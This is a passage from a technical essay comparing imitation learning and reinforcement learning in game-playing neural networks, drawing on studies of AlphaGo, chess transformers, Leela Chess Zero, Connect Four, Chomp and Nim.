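That explains how a winning player can have a low score, but not why the supervised network lost more often. A harmless disagreement never loses a game by itself, but it can make later turns harder. A perfect defender wins from a potential of either 0.5 or 0.625, but a fallible one is better off at 0.5 because the attacker has fewer ways to give it a dangerous choice.

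Agreeing with the formula should therefore have helped the supervised network stay out of trouble. Its extra losses need another explanation.

### How the opponent sets the number of critical turns

The attacker's splits determine which of the defender's turns are critical. When the potential φ is below 1, an exactly even split makes both choices safe, because each set gets φ/2, less than the 0.5 that makes a turn critical. The surviving pieces then move up a level, which returns the potential to φ. An attacker who could split the pieces evenly on every turn would therefore lose to a defender who chose at random.

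Critical turns still arise because the attacker runs out of even splits. Nobody can divide a single piece, and the pieces get fewer as they climb. On a board with K = 4, suppose all the pieces start at level 0, the attacker splits them as evenly as possible, and the defender follows the formula:

| Pieces at the start | Potential | Splits on the four turns | Critical turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4–4, 2–2, 1–1, 1–0 | 1 |
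| 12 | 0.75 | 6–6, 3–3, 2–1, 1–0 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.875 | 7–7, 4–3, 2–1, 1–0 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | 8–7, 4–3, 2–1, 1–0 | 4 |

The attacker can also make a turn critical on purpose. With 12 pieces, the defender can safely destroy either set after a first split of 6–6. A split of 8–4 gives the sets potentials of 0.5 and 0.25, and the defender loses by destroying the smaller one. If the defender destroys the larger set instead, the potential drops from 0.75 to 0.5, which weakens the attacker's position.

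Near-even splits guarantee the attacker a win only when φ is at least 1. Below that, the attacker's best strategy depends on the errors the defender tends to make. A mistake can be fatal only if the two sets' potentials differ by at least 1 − φ, which is 0.2 at φ = 0.8 and 0.05 at φ = 0.95. A defender that errs only when the potentials are close would therefore be safe at 0.8 but could lose at 0.95.

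All this follows from the theorem about potentials. Raghu and colleagues don't report how many critical turns their attackers created, but the reasoning fits their finding that defenders trained against the optimal attacker did much worse against one that always split unevenly. The new attacker could make the outcome depend on decisions that had seldom mattered in training.

### Equal weight for unequal mistakes

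The supervised network's training labels marked only which set had the higher potential, so its training didn't put more weight on critical turns. This matters only if the network makes mistakes. Although the formula is simple, a network may learn its weights only roughly, because on a board with K = 15, a piece at the top counts 32,768 times as much as one at the bottom. A classification loss then penalizes an error that loses a game the same amount as an equally confident error that doesn't affect the result.

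*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem using the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that minimizes disagreement with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff at once.

Their remedy, AggreVaTe, is a form of cost-sensitive imitation, which trains a learner on what its choices cost:

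1. The current learner performs the task up to a random moment.
2. It tries some action there.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task, and the algorithm records the total cost from that moment on.
4. The learner trains on all the records so far to choose actions with low costs.

These recorded costs correspond to the Q values in the performance difference lemma. In the Attacker-Defender game, if the formula were the expert and the attacker played perfectly, a terminal mistake would have a cost 1 higher than the better choice, and no other choice would add any cost. Harmless turns would therefore not affect training, and neither would positions that are lost whichever set the defender destroys.

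After enough rounds, AggreVaTe's extra cost over the expert is at most T times the best available learner's average cost error per turn. The guarantee is useful only if some learner of the chosen type can come close to the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short road between two cliffs, though no available learner can stay on it. Because the expert's costs are low there, AggreVaTe still favors the short road over a longer, safer one. A cost-trained defender could have a milder version of this problem. It would treat potentials of 0.5 and 0.625 as equally good because the formula wins from both, even if the defender's own play is less reliable from 0.625.

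The best controlled evidence that weighting matters comes from Hex, where training on each move's share of search visits gained about 50 Elo points. These shares give less weight to choices between nearly equal moves. The gain was modest, and the shares don't measure exactly how much a move lowers the chance of winning.

### Training positions unlike those met in play

A network's moves affect which positions it meets next, so it may face positions unlike those it trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this shift can make errors compound. Suppose a learner disagrees with an expert in a share ε of the positions the expert reaches, and each turn carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T turns, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number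 of turns on which the learner could make its first mistake, and the other from the number of later turns that mistake can affect. With T = 10 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 5, compared with 0.5 if each mistake affected only its own turn.

This quadratic limit is too pessimistic for a game that ends in a win or a loss, since a player can lose it only once. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state the limit as roughly R·T·ε, where R is the range of the total reward. With R = 1, the same numbers give 0.5, or half the games, as in the worst case for a player with 95% accuracy.

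Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to deal with the shift. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then performs the task itself, the expert labels the positions the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the labels collected so far. These steps repeat, so the training set gradually fills with situations that the learner's mistakes create.

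In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a learner that copied a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., a learner that copied an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data contained no examples of getting unstuck. With DAgger, the learner picked up how to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

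DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where a program's previous guess is only a small part of the input for the next letter. A program trained with ordinary supervised learning identified 83.6% of letters correctly, and one trained with DAgger identified 85.5%.

DAgger guarantees an extra loss of at most about u·T·ε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own positions and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss. This guarantee is most useful when the expert can quickly recover from the learner's errors. In the Attacker-Defender game, a defender can't recover from a fatal mistake against a perfect attacker, so u is the value of the whole game. The guarantee is then no better than the R·T·ε limit for ordinary imitation, though DAgger could still lower the error rate itself.

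Later theory is more favorable to ordinary imitation. Foster and colleagues proved that a network trained with the usual log loss needs no more example games for long tasks than for short ones, if it can represent the expert's policy, it uses the same weights on every turn, and the total reward stays in a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task.

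It is unclear how much distribution shift affected the supervised network in the Attacker-Defender game. Theories of imitation usually assume that the expert supplies both the positions and the labels, but Raghu and colleagues took the positions from the reinforcement learning defender and the labels from the formula. Even a network that followed the formula perfectly would soon depart from the games in its training data, because the defender in those games often chose differently. But the data included every position the defender saw while learning, presumably with many from its early, clumsy games. That would have given the supervised network more varied examples than a perfect player's games could.

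Programs trained by self-play can also have this problem. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* describes a program based on MuZero that learned tic-tac-toe (Unverzagt, 2023). As the program improved, its training games rarely included what happens after a bad move. When tested on all possible decisions, it made about 340 bad ones on average. When its training games began with more random moves before it returned to its normal play, the average fell to 0.8.

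### Separating the explanations

A supervised network with no errors would never lose from a won position. All the costs in the lemma would be zero, so it wouldn't matter how mistakes were weighted or which positions were used for training. The reversal that Raghu and colleagues found therefore depends on the errors left after training, and enough further training might have removed it.

Harmless disagreements can explain the reinforcement learning network's low accuracy. Equal weighting, distribution shift or both could explain the supervised network's extra losses. The training as described certainly uses equal weighting, but the amount of shift is unknown. The wider gap in reward at larger K isn't evidence for one explanation over the other, because any difference in the rate of fatal mistakes, whatever its cause, has more turns to add up in a longer game.

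Two experiments could help separate distribution shift from equal weighting, and labeling the positions would take little work because the formula gives the correct move in any position. The first would use DAgger to train the supervised network on positions from its own games, still counting every wrong move equally. If its losses fell to the reinforcement-learning network's level, distribution shift would be the main cause. The second would keep the original positions but weight each one by how much a wrong move there would hurt the player's chances. An improvement would suggest that equal weighting was a cause. Raghu and colleagues report neither experiment.

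Each remedy may also depend on the other. Viano and colleagues prove that learning to match an expert's results, without copying arbitrary choices between equally good moves, can work with a simpler network if the expert also labels the positions the learner reaches. Without those labels, the advantage can disappear. In their tests on standard control tasks, a method that combined the two ideas beat methods that used only one, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Network size was probably not the obstacle in the Attacker-Defender case, because the formula is so simple.

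### The same question in Go

Go adds a problem that the Attacker-Defender game doesn't have. A network that reproduced its amateur teachers' choices without error would still play like an amateur. Supervised training aims to close only the gap between the network and the amateurs, and the amateurs themselves fall short of perfect play.

Nobody can measure the gap between the amateurs and perfect play, because that would require knowing the exact value of every position they reach. As a result, nobody can tell how many of the human-trained network's losing moves copied amateur mistakes and how many were its own errors in positions where the amateurs would have played well.

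DeepMind's result could be due to weak human moves in the training data, to counting every mistake equally however serious it was, or to both. The comparison can't separate these explanations because training on AlphaGo Zero's search probabilities changed both at once. The probabilities came from a stronger player than the amateurs, and they were spread across several moves when the search found little difference between them. Distribution shift may also have contributed, since the human-trained network learned only from positions in human games.

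The 2016 policy network that lacked information about ladders predicted human moves slightly more accurately than the standard network, but lost most of the games between them. Both had learned from human moves on the same server, so better teachers can't explain the difference. The result suggests that accuracy can be misleading in Go because it counts all mistakes equally, however much each one hurts the chance of winning.

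## How the ranking changes with the target and the test

The first AlphaGo had two policy networks, and which one was better depended on whether the program searched. In experiments with chess and other games, rankings also changed with the training target, the opponent and the kind of test, though some stayed the same.

### AlphaGo's two policy networks

Without search, the network improved by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate humans. But the imitating network worked better in the full program, which used search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because it gave the search a wider choice of promising moves, and the search formula shows how a wider choice could help.

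The search gives each move a bonus proportional to the probability the network assigns it. Suppose that, in AlphaGo Zero's version of the formula, c_puct is 1, the favorite move has an average evaluation of 0.1, and an alternative counts as 0 until the search tries it. If the network gives the alternative a probability of 1% and the favorite the rest, the search first tries the alternative after about 260 simulations. At 0.1%, this takes about 12,000. A network that gives one move almost all the probability can therefore keep the search from trying a better one, even if its favorite is usually right.

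The order was reversed for position values, where a value function based on the self-play network's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitating network's games. The finished program therefore took its move probabilities from imitation and its position values from self-play. Silver and colleagues give no win rates for either choice, so the size of these effects is unknown.

### One chess engine and three training targets

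In chess, a strong engine can label many more positions than human experts could, and it can label them in several ways. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from human games on the online server Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, evaluate them. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on three different targets:

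- the value of the position, which is Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning;
- the value of each legal move in the position;
- the move with the highest value.

A network trained to predict the best move learns by imitation, as the human-trained Go network did, but it imitates an engine instead of people. When several moves tied for the highest value, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily, so the network had to learn some choices that made no difference.

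The networks used to compare the targets had 9 million weights. The table gives ratings relative to the network that learned the best move.

| Target | Move accuracy (reference: Stockfish's choice) | Puzzles solved | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each legal move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
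| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy and puzzle figures come from training on a million games. A position has about 30 legal moves, so those games provided about 30 times as many move values as position values. When Ruoss and colleagues trained every network on 40 million examples instead, the networks trained on move values and position values performed about equally well. The imitating network came last in both comparisons.

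The gap between the second and third rows is far larger in playing strength than in accuracy. The network that learned position values matched Stockfish's choice only 1.8 percentage points more often, but its rating was 257 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 81% against the other network. Both networks had the same teacher, so a better teacher cannot explain the difference.

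Part of the difference may come from how the networks chose their moves. The imitating network ran once per position and played its most probable move. The other two ran once for every legal move, which took far more computing, and the position-value network in effect looked one move ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason is that the best-move target discards all of Stockfish's information about the other moves. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. In the Hex experiment that changed only the form of the target, the fuller target gained about 50 points, much less than 257.

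AlphaZero-type programs offer some indirect evidence, because their policy output is trained on each move's share of the search visits. If Ruoss and colleagues are right, these programs should play almost as well by choosing the most probable move as by choosing the move with the best resulting value. The gap was 126 points for the Leela Chess Zero network they tested, but 215 for AlphaZero's. Training on visit shares therefore does not reliably remove the disadvantage of choosing the most probable move.

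Of two other changes to the training data, one mattered much less than the target and the other much more. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move barely changed the student's puzzle score, which was 83.3% instead of 84.0%. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions. When they kept the duplicates, so that positions appeared as often as they do in real games, the score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They attribute the drop to less variety, since common openings then make up more of the training data.

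### Puzzles, games and opponents

The largest network in that study, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

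The network had trouble finishing games because of its training target. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three moves had the same value as a mate in five. The network could switch from one winning plan to another without carrying out either, and sometimes drew or even lost. This resembles the programs for solved games that circle among winning positions. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The network's playing-strength ratings therefore reflect a little help from an engine that searches.

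Networks rank differently on chess puzzles than in games. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network of 6 million weights on self-play games and compared it with the 9-million-weight network from Ruoss and colleagues. Monroe and Chalmers's network had the higher rating, 2,105 to 2,007, but solved 65.3% of the puzzles, while Ruoss's solved 85.5%.

A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution, and most puzzles depend on a tactical move that is easy to miss. The small self-play-trained network chose its move in a single evaluation, whereas the network it was compared with evaluated every legal move. Evaluating every move may help more in such positions than in ordinary ones. Size also mattered, because a 240-million-weight network that Monroe and Chalmers trained in much the same way as the small one solved 93.5%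 of the puzzles. That matched the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues in the same comparison, and the Monroe and Chalmers network was rated 48 points higher.

A puzzle set contains critical positions that someone chose to collect, where a wrong move usually hurts a player's chances a lot. A player's own games may produce other kinds of critical positions, so the set may not be a good test of how the player handles them.

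A network's rating can also drop when the starting position changes. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows, the 9-million-weight network was rated only 1,539 against programs, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. The pieces move the same way in both games, so much of the network's skill seems to have depended on familiar kinds of positions.

### Leela's networks and stored games

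Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that recreates AlphaZero's method for chess. Its networks have the same two training targets as AlphaGo Zero's, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Leela's developers first got their training data from the full self-play loop. More recently, they have also trained new networks on games from earlier runs.

Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million stored games, each with about 200 positions. An older Leela network had generated these games, searching 600 positions per move. The new network generated none, and preliminary tests showed no loss of quality from using a fixed collection. DeepMind also used stored games to test four network designs, but Monroe and Chalmers's networks became leading chess players.

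In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Leela-CF, a network of a newer design with 191 million weights, on games from a 2024 run. They used only games from after the run's playing strength had levelled off. They compared Leela-CF with the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues and with an older Leela network of about the same size, built from convolutional layers like AlphaGo's.

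| Network and way of choosing moves | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, best value after one move | 2,466 | 97.2% |
| Leela-CF, most probable move | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, highest move value | 2,299 | 94.2% |
| Older Leela network, best value after one move | 2,168 | 92.5% |
| Older Leela network, most probable move | 2,096 | 82.1% |

Leela-CF and the network from Ruoss and colleagues both came from supervised learning. Leela-CF learned from records of self-play with search, and the other network learned from a conventional engine's evaluations. Leela-CF ranks higher, but its design also suits chess better, because it treats each square as a separate unit of input and adapts to how the pieces move. Its lead therefore doesn't show that self-play records are the better target. The older Leela network ranks last even though it also came from the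 Leela project, so a better target or source of games is not enough on its own for a high rank.

Monroe and colleagues found that students reached almost the same strength whether the stored games they learned from were generated by convolutional networks or by the newer type. This suggests that the teacher's strength when it searches matters more than the kind of network it uses.

Leela-CF also remained stronger than the older Leela network when search was added, whereas the ranking of the first AlphaGo's policy networks had reversed. In 2,000-game matches at three time limits, the full engine played more than 100 Elo points better with Leela-CF than with the older network. Versions of Leela with networks of the new type also beat Stockfish to win several computer tournaments.

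Whether Leela counts as reinforcement learning or supervised learning depends partly on which stage of training is being described. Ruoss and colleagues list the Leela network they tested under reinforcement learning. A network like Leela-CF is itself trained by supervised learning, but its training data would not exist without an earlier self-play run.

### One design for predicting humans and for winning

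*Chessformer* also applies nearly the same design to human games. The largest of these networks, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of the moves that Lichess players made in a standard test set; the previous record was 55.9%. The test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game and positions where players were short of time.

Monroe and colleagues conclude that predicting humans well and playing well "need not be opposing goals". This holds for the network design, since the same improvements helped with both tasks, but it does not mean that a single trained network is best at both. Maia-3 and Leela-CF learned from different games with different targets, and they have not played a match against each other.

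Maia-3's inputs show how predicting human moves differs from finding the best move. The network receives both players' ratings, because a beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position. Adding the seven previous positions also improved its predictions substantially. The best move in chess depends only on the current position, apart from repetition rules and a few similar details. But people follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal some of those plans.

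When the target stays fixed, accuracy and strength can still rise together. Among small networks trained on the same Leela games, the one with the new board representation was 1.9 percentage points better at predicting the search's moves than the one with the simplest representation, and 83 Elo points stronger. The 2016 Go networks showed a similar relation between accuracy and strength. Comparing accuracy is more informative when the networks share a target and training data than when one learned from humans and the other from a search.

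Even then, nobody should expect perfect accuracy, partly because Leela's self-play includes some randomness, as Monroe and colleagues point out.

### Can an imitator outplay its teachers?

Chess transformers can learn from engine evaluations or from game records alone, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work. A model that learns only from records has no direct information about which moves were good, so it might seem unable to play better than the people in those records.

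In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models that learned chess from written game records. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character of a record, without being given the board or the rules. The researchers trained the models on Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third.

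The first two models played better than everyone they had learned from. Both reached a rating of about 1,500, although the first was nearer 1,450 in the detailed analysis. They did this at a temperature close to zero, so they almost always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. The third model did not surpass the maximum rating of the players it had learned from.

Averaging explains how this is possible. Suppose every position has ten legal moves, only one of them good, and the training games come equally from two players. One plays perfectly in half of all positions and at random in the rest, and the other does the reverse. Each player finds the good move 55% of the time, because a random choice is right one time in ten.

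A network that learns the average of the two gives the good move a probability of 0.55 in every position and each bad move a probability of 0.05. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it too is right 55% of the time. If it always plays the most probable move, it is always right, because the players make different mistakes and averaging their play leaves each bad move less probable than the good one.

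Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that draws moves at the frequencies it learned cannot beat its best teacher if every teacher is equally likely to supply the answer in any position. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most popular moves, so it can beat that teacher if those moves are better on average than the teacher's own. A single teacher is enough if that teacher usually finds the right move and otherwise errs at random.

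They also checked where the gains came from, using 100 games in which the model with the lowest rating cap played Stockfish at its easiest level. Playing the most probable move instead of drawing one at random raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, some of which gained more than 5 points. The model's first choice matched that of full-strength Stockfish in 29.6% of positions, up from 22.6%. This fits the explanation of why some mistakes matter far more than others, although Stockfish's estimates are not exact.

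Voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the teachers share. If six players in ten fall for the same trap, a network that plays the most popular move makes the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why their third model failed. A 1,000-rated player may play like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1,500-rated player may not play like a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. Moves were less varied in the games with the higher rating cap, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle game.

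*Transcendence* therefore shows that an imitator can be better than its teachers, but not that imitation has no limit. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

The result also suggests that AlphaGo's 80% figure may partly reflect how the networks' moves were chosen. In those games, DeepMind picked the self-play network's moves at random, according to the probabilities the network gave them. If it did the same for the imitating network, that network would sometimes have played the rare blunders it had learned from humans. The gap might then have been smaller if both networks had always played their most probable moves.

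Voting has less to correct when a student learns from a single strong teacher. Stockfish, with the time limit Ruoss and colleagues used for labeling, was rated 2,711 against programs. Their largest student reached 2,299 on roughly the same scale. They thought a student trained this way was unlikely to greatly surpass its teacher. Search can also help a student surpass its teacher, since a player that looks ahead can correct the moves its network learned. DeepMind's human-trained Go player learned only from amateurs, but it used search and was rated above the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

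General language models can also learn chess by imitation. Ruoss and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the full record of each game, and it reached a rating of 1,755 on Lichess, mostly against other programs. It solved 66.5% of their puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's policy network without search. The same model predicted 53.7% of human moves in the test set used for Maia-3, more than the 52.0% predicted by Maia-2, a network built for that task. It learned from text and then from instruction training, so these results show what imitation can achieve but not how much rewards for winning would add.

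### Human games as a starting point for self-play

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, relied on human games, unlike AlphaGo Zero. StarCraft II is a video game whose players control many units at once and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how AlphaStar's training began with supervised learning on recorded human games. The program also received a summary of a strategy taken from human data, such as the order in which to construct buildings, so human games influenced its choice of strategy as well as its initial weights.

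Supervised learning alone gave AlphaStar an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. Its final agents, one for each of the game's three playable races, were rated between 5,835 and 6,275. DeepMind (2019) reports that this placed them above 99.8% of active players, and that reinforcement learning started only from agents trained by supervised learning. The improvement therefore shows how much reinforcement learning added to a player trained to imitate humans, but not how much worse the final agents would have been without the human games.

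Human games may plausibly matter more in StarCraft than in Go. A beginner in StarCraft must carry out a long series of sensible actions before any of them brings any benefit, and random play may seldom get that far. In Go, even random players finish their games, and the rules always produce a winner to learn from.

The two stages can be studied more closely in Reconnaissance Blind Chess, where players cannot see the opponent's pieces. Before each move, they inspect a three-by-three area of the board, and they win by capturing the king. *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) follows the first AlphaGo's method but uses no search, because the player doesn't know the true position.

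Bertram and colleagues first trained their network to predict actions in public game records, including actions by weak and losing players. It predicted 48.3% of moves and 49.7% of inspections in games it had not seen. Its rating on the game's public leaderboard was 1,118, about the same as that of a simple player based on Stockfish (1,111). They then trained it with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO in games against earlier versions of itself. Its rating rose to 1,330, which put it 27th out of 84.

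A gain of 212 Elo points gives an expected score of about 77%. During training, the improved network won more than 80% of its direct games against the supervised one. That is close to the AlphaGo figure, although the games and networks are very different.

Bertram and colleagues explain the gain by noting that supervised training weighted all moves equally, so capturing the king counted no more than a standard opening move, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded only winning. The supervised network also learned bad habits from its examples, such as inspecting squares at the edge of the board even though another choice always reveals at least as much.

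The supervised stage probably helped too, because the network had 4,673 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position, and training did not rule out the illegal ones. But no run started from random weights, so the benefit of the game records was not measured. An earlier program for the same game, based on AlphaZero's method, barely beat a random player. That program also tried to guess the hidden position and search from there, so its failure cannot be attributed to the lack of a supervised start.

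## Strong play and perfect play

A program can win almost every game and still choose losing moves in many positions, as long as its opponents don't reach those positions or don't punish the errors. In solved games and small chess endgames, researchers can check every move against an oracle to measure how close self-play comes to perfect play.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs by AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it together with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

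Each program played 60 games against itself, spread over three training runs. In Chomp, Kong and colleagues scored only the moves made from winning positions, because every move from a losing position loses. Chomp has no draws, so each error they counted turned a win into a loss. In Connect Four they scored every move, counting a move as correct only if it led to the fastest win or the slowest loss. They also tested the programs on a few dozen positions reached by random legal moves.

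| Game | Training | Games without an error | Move accuracy in games (reference: solver) | Move accuracy in random positions (reference: solver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | self-play plus solver moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | self-play plus solver moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
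| Chomp, 10 by 11 | self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | self-play plus solver moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

No program trained by self-play alone played a single game without an error. In Chomp, they opened every game with a losing move. In Connect Four, their first error came at about the second move on average.

The 78.5% accuracy for Connect Four counts some harmless disagreements with the solver as errors. Kong and colleagues print one 39-move game in full, in which eight moves differ from the solver's choices. Three only delayed a win or hastened a loss. The other five changed the result that best play would lead to. The first player opened with a losing move, the second player made a move that turned the win into a draw, and after three more such errors the first player won. If every move that kept the result counted as correct, accuracy in this game would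 be 87% instead of 79%.

Plain self-play did much better on square Chomp boards. In the games shown for 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the first player made no errors. Its moves follow a simple strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. This strategy doesn't work on a board with unequal sides, so the results on square boards may only show that self-play can find an easy rule.

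### Adding the solver's moves to self-play

Kong and colleagues then gave the network a second move target. Its loss became

L = L_policy + L_value + λ·L_aux, with L_aux = −Σ q(a) log p(a).

The first two terms are the usual ones, which compare the network's output with search results and game results. In the third, p is the network's move probabilities, and q divides nearly all of its probability equally among the moves the solver rates best. λ sets the third term's weight. Self-play, search and the value target stayed the same.

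In Connect Four, the extra term delayed the first error to about the sixth move, but no game was error-free. The effect was much larger in Chomp. On the 10-by-11 board, the program got all 793 scored moves right but chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that a program which plays perfectly from the start may be unprepared for positions that perfect play never reaches. That is plausible, but the 9-by-10 board showed the opposite pattern, with errors in 26 of 60 games and none in 34 random positions. The samples are also small. Getting 29 out of 35 right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 92%.

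The study also measured how often self-play trains the network on a false value for a position. In Connect Four, the plain program reached 814 positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win 117 of them, so the value target for those 117 was a win. These false targets can't fully explain the errors, because their share of the lost positions was slightly higher with the solver's help, at 17.4% instead of 14.4%.

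These programs learned from only 14,000 self-play games in Connect Four and 7,000 in Chomp, compared with 4.9 million for the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, so longer training might have removed many of the errors. Kong and colleagues describe the plain programs as strong, but they measured only agreement with the solvers and report no games against other opponents.

The experiment shows that exact labels can make a self-play program more accurate, but not whether the more accurate program would win more games. Its main gap as a comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning is that no network learned from the solver's moves alone. It therefore doesn't show how either self-play program would do against a purely supervised network like the one Raghu and colleagues trained.

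Kong and colleagues claimed in their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, that their method reached "perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four". The full paper doesn't support this. In Chomp, only the games on a 10-by-11 board were free of errors, and in Connect Four about one move in seven differed from the solver's choice.

A longer training run in Connect Four also left errors far from the end of the game. AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent* describes a program that played up to 75,000 games against itself on a desktop computer. Its developers tested it on positions with known values and counted a move as a mistake only if another move gave a better result, so a slow win counted the same as a fast one. The program made few mistakes that planning 14 moves ahead could have revealed, but was still unreliable in openings and in long-term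 decisions. The results appear only as curves.

### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tables

Leela comes much closer to perfect play in small chess endgames. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested it on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. These were all the won and drawn positions, across nine types of endgame, in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it did so.

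They compared a strong network with an early one from the same self-play run, which had received only 60 updates since its random start. Adding up the mistakes in all nine endgames gives these rates:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the early one with search. With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. None were in the three-piece endgames, and more than half were in positions where each side had a king and a pawn.

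The network on its own made more mistakes in rare kinds of position. In queen-against-rook endgames, for example, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws, and the network's error rate on those draws was about 2%, roughly eight times its rate for that endgame as a whole.

Search sometimes replaced the network's first choice with a worse move. In one position the network ranked the winning move first, but every search of up to 1,600 simulations chose a move that only draws, because the value output rated that move too highly. The search settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations. In another position it took about 12,000.

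In harder positions, a search guided by a network can miss a win for much longer. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame problem with a forced checkmate in 15 moves. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it, and 92.5% of those positions followed a single wrong first move. Stockfish found the checkmate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela found it only after the researchers played the first move for it.

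Haque and colleagues' error rates also weight every position equally. They don't show how often Leela would reach the difficult positions in real games, or how often an opponent could force it into them.

### Nim and parity

Some games have a very short rule for perfect play that self-play still has great trouble finding. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim, like Chomp, is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position.

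To play Nim perfectly, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player wins by making every column even. Here is the starting position that Zhou and Riis used with five heaps:

| Heap size | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
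| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd. Taking the whole heap of nine makes both of them even and wins.

Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so seeing all but one of the digits is no better than guessing. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. A network that learns gradually from such partial clues has nothing to start from in Nim. The formula for the Attacker-Defender game is much easier in this respect, since every piece adds a fixed amount.

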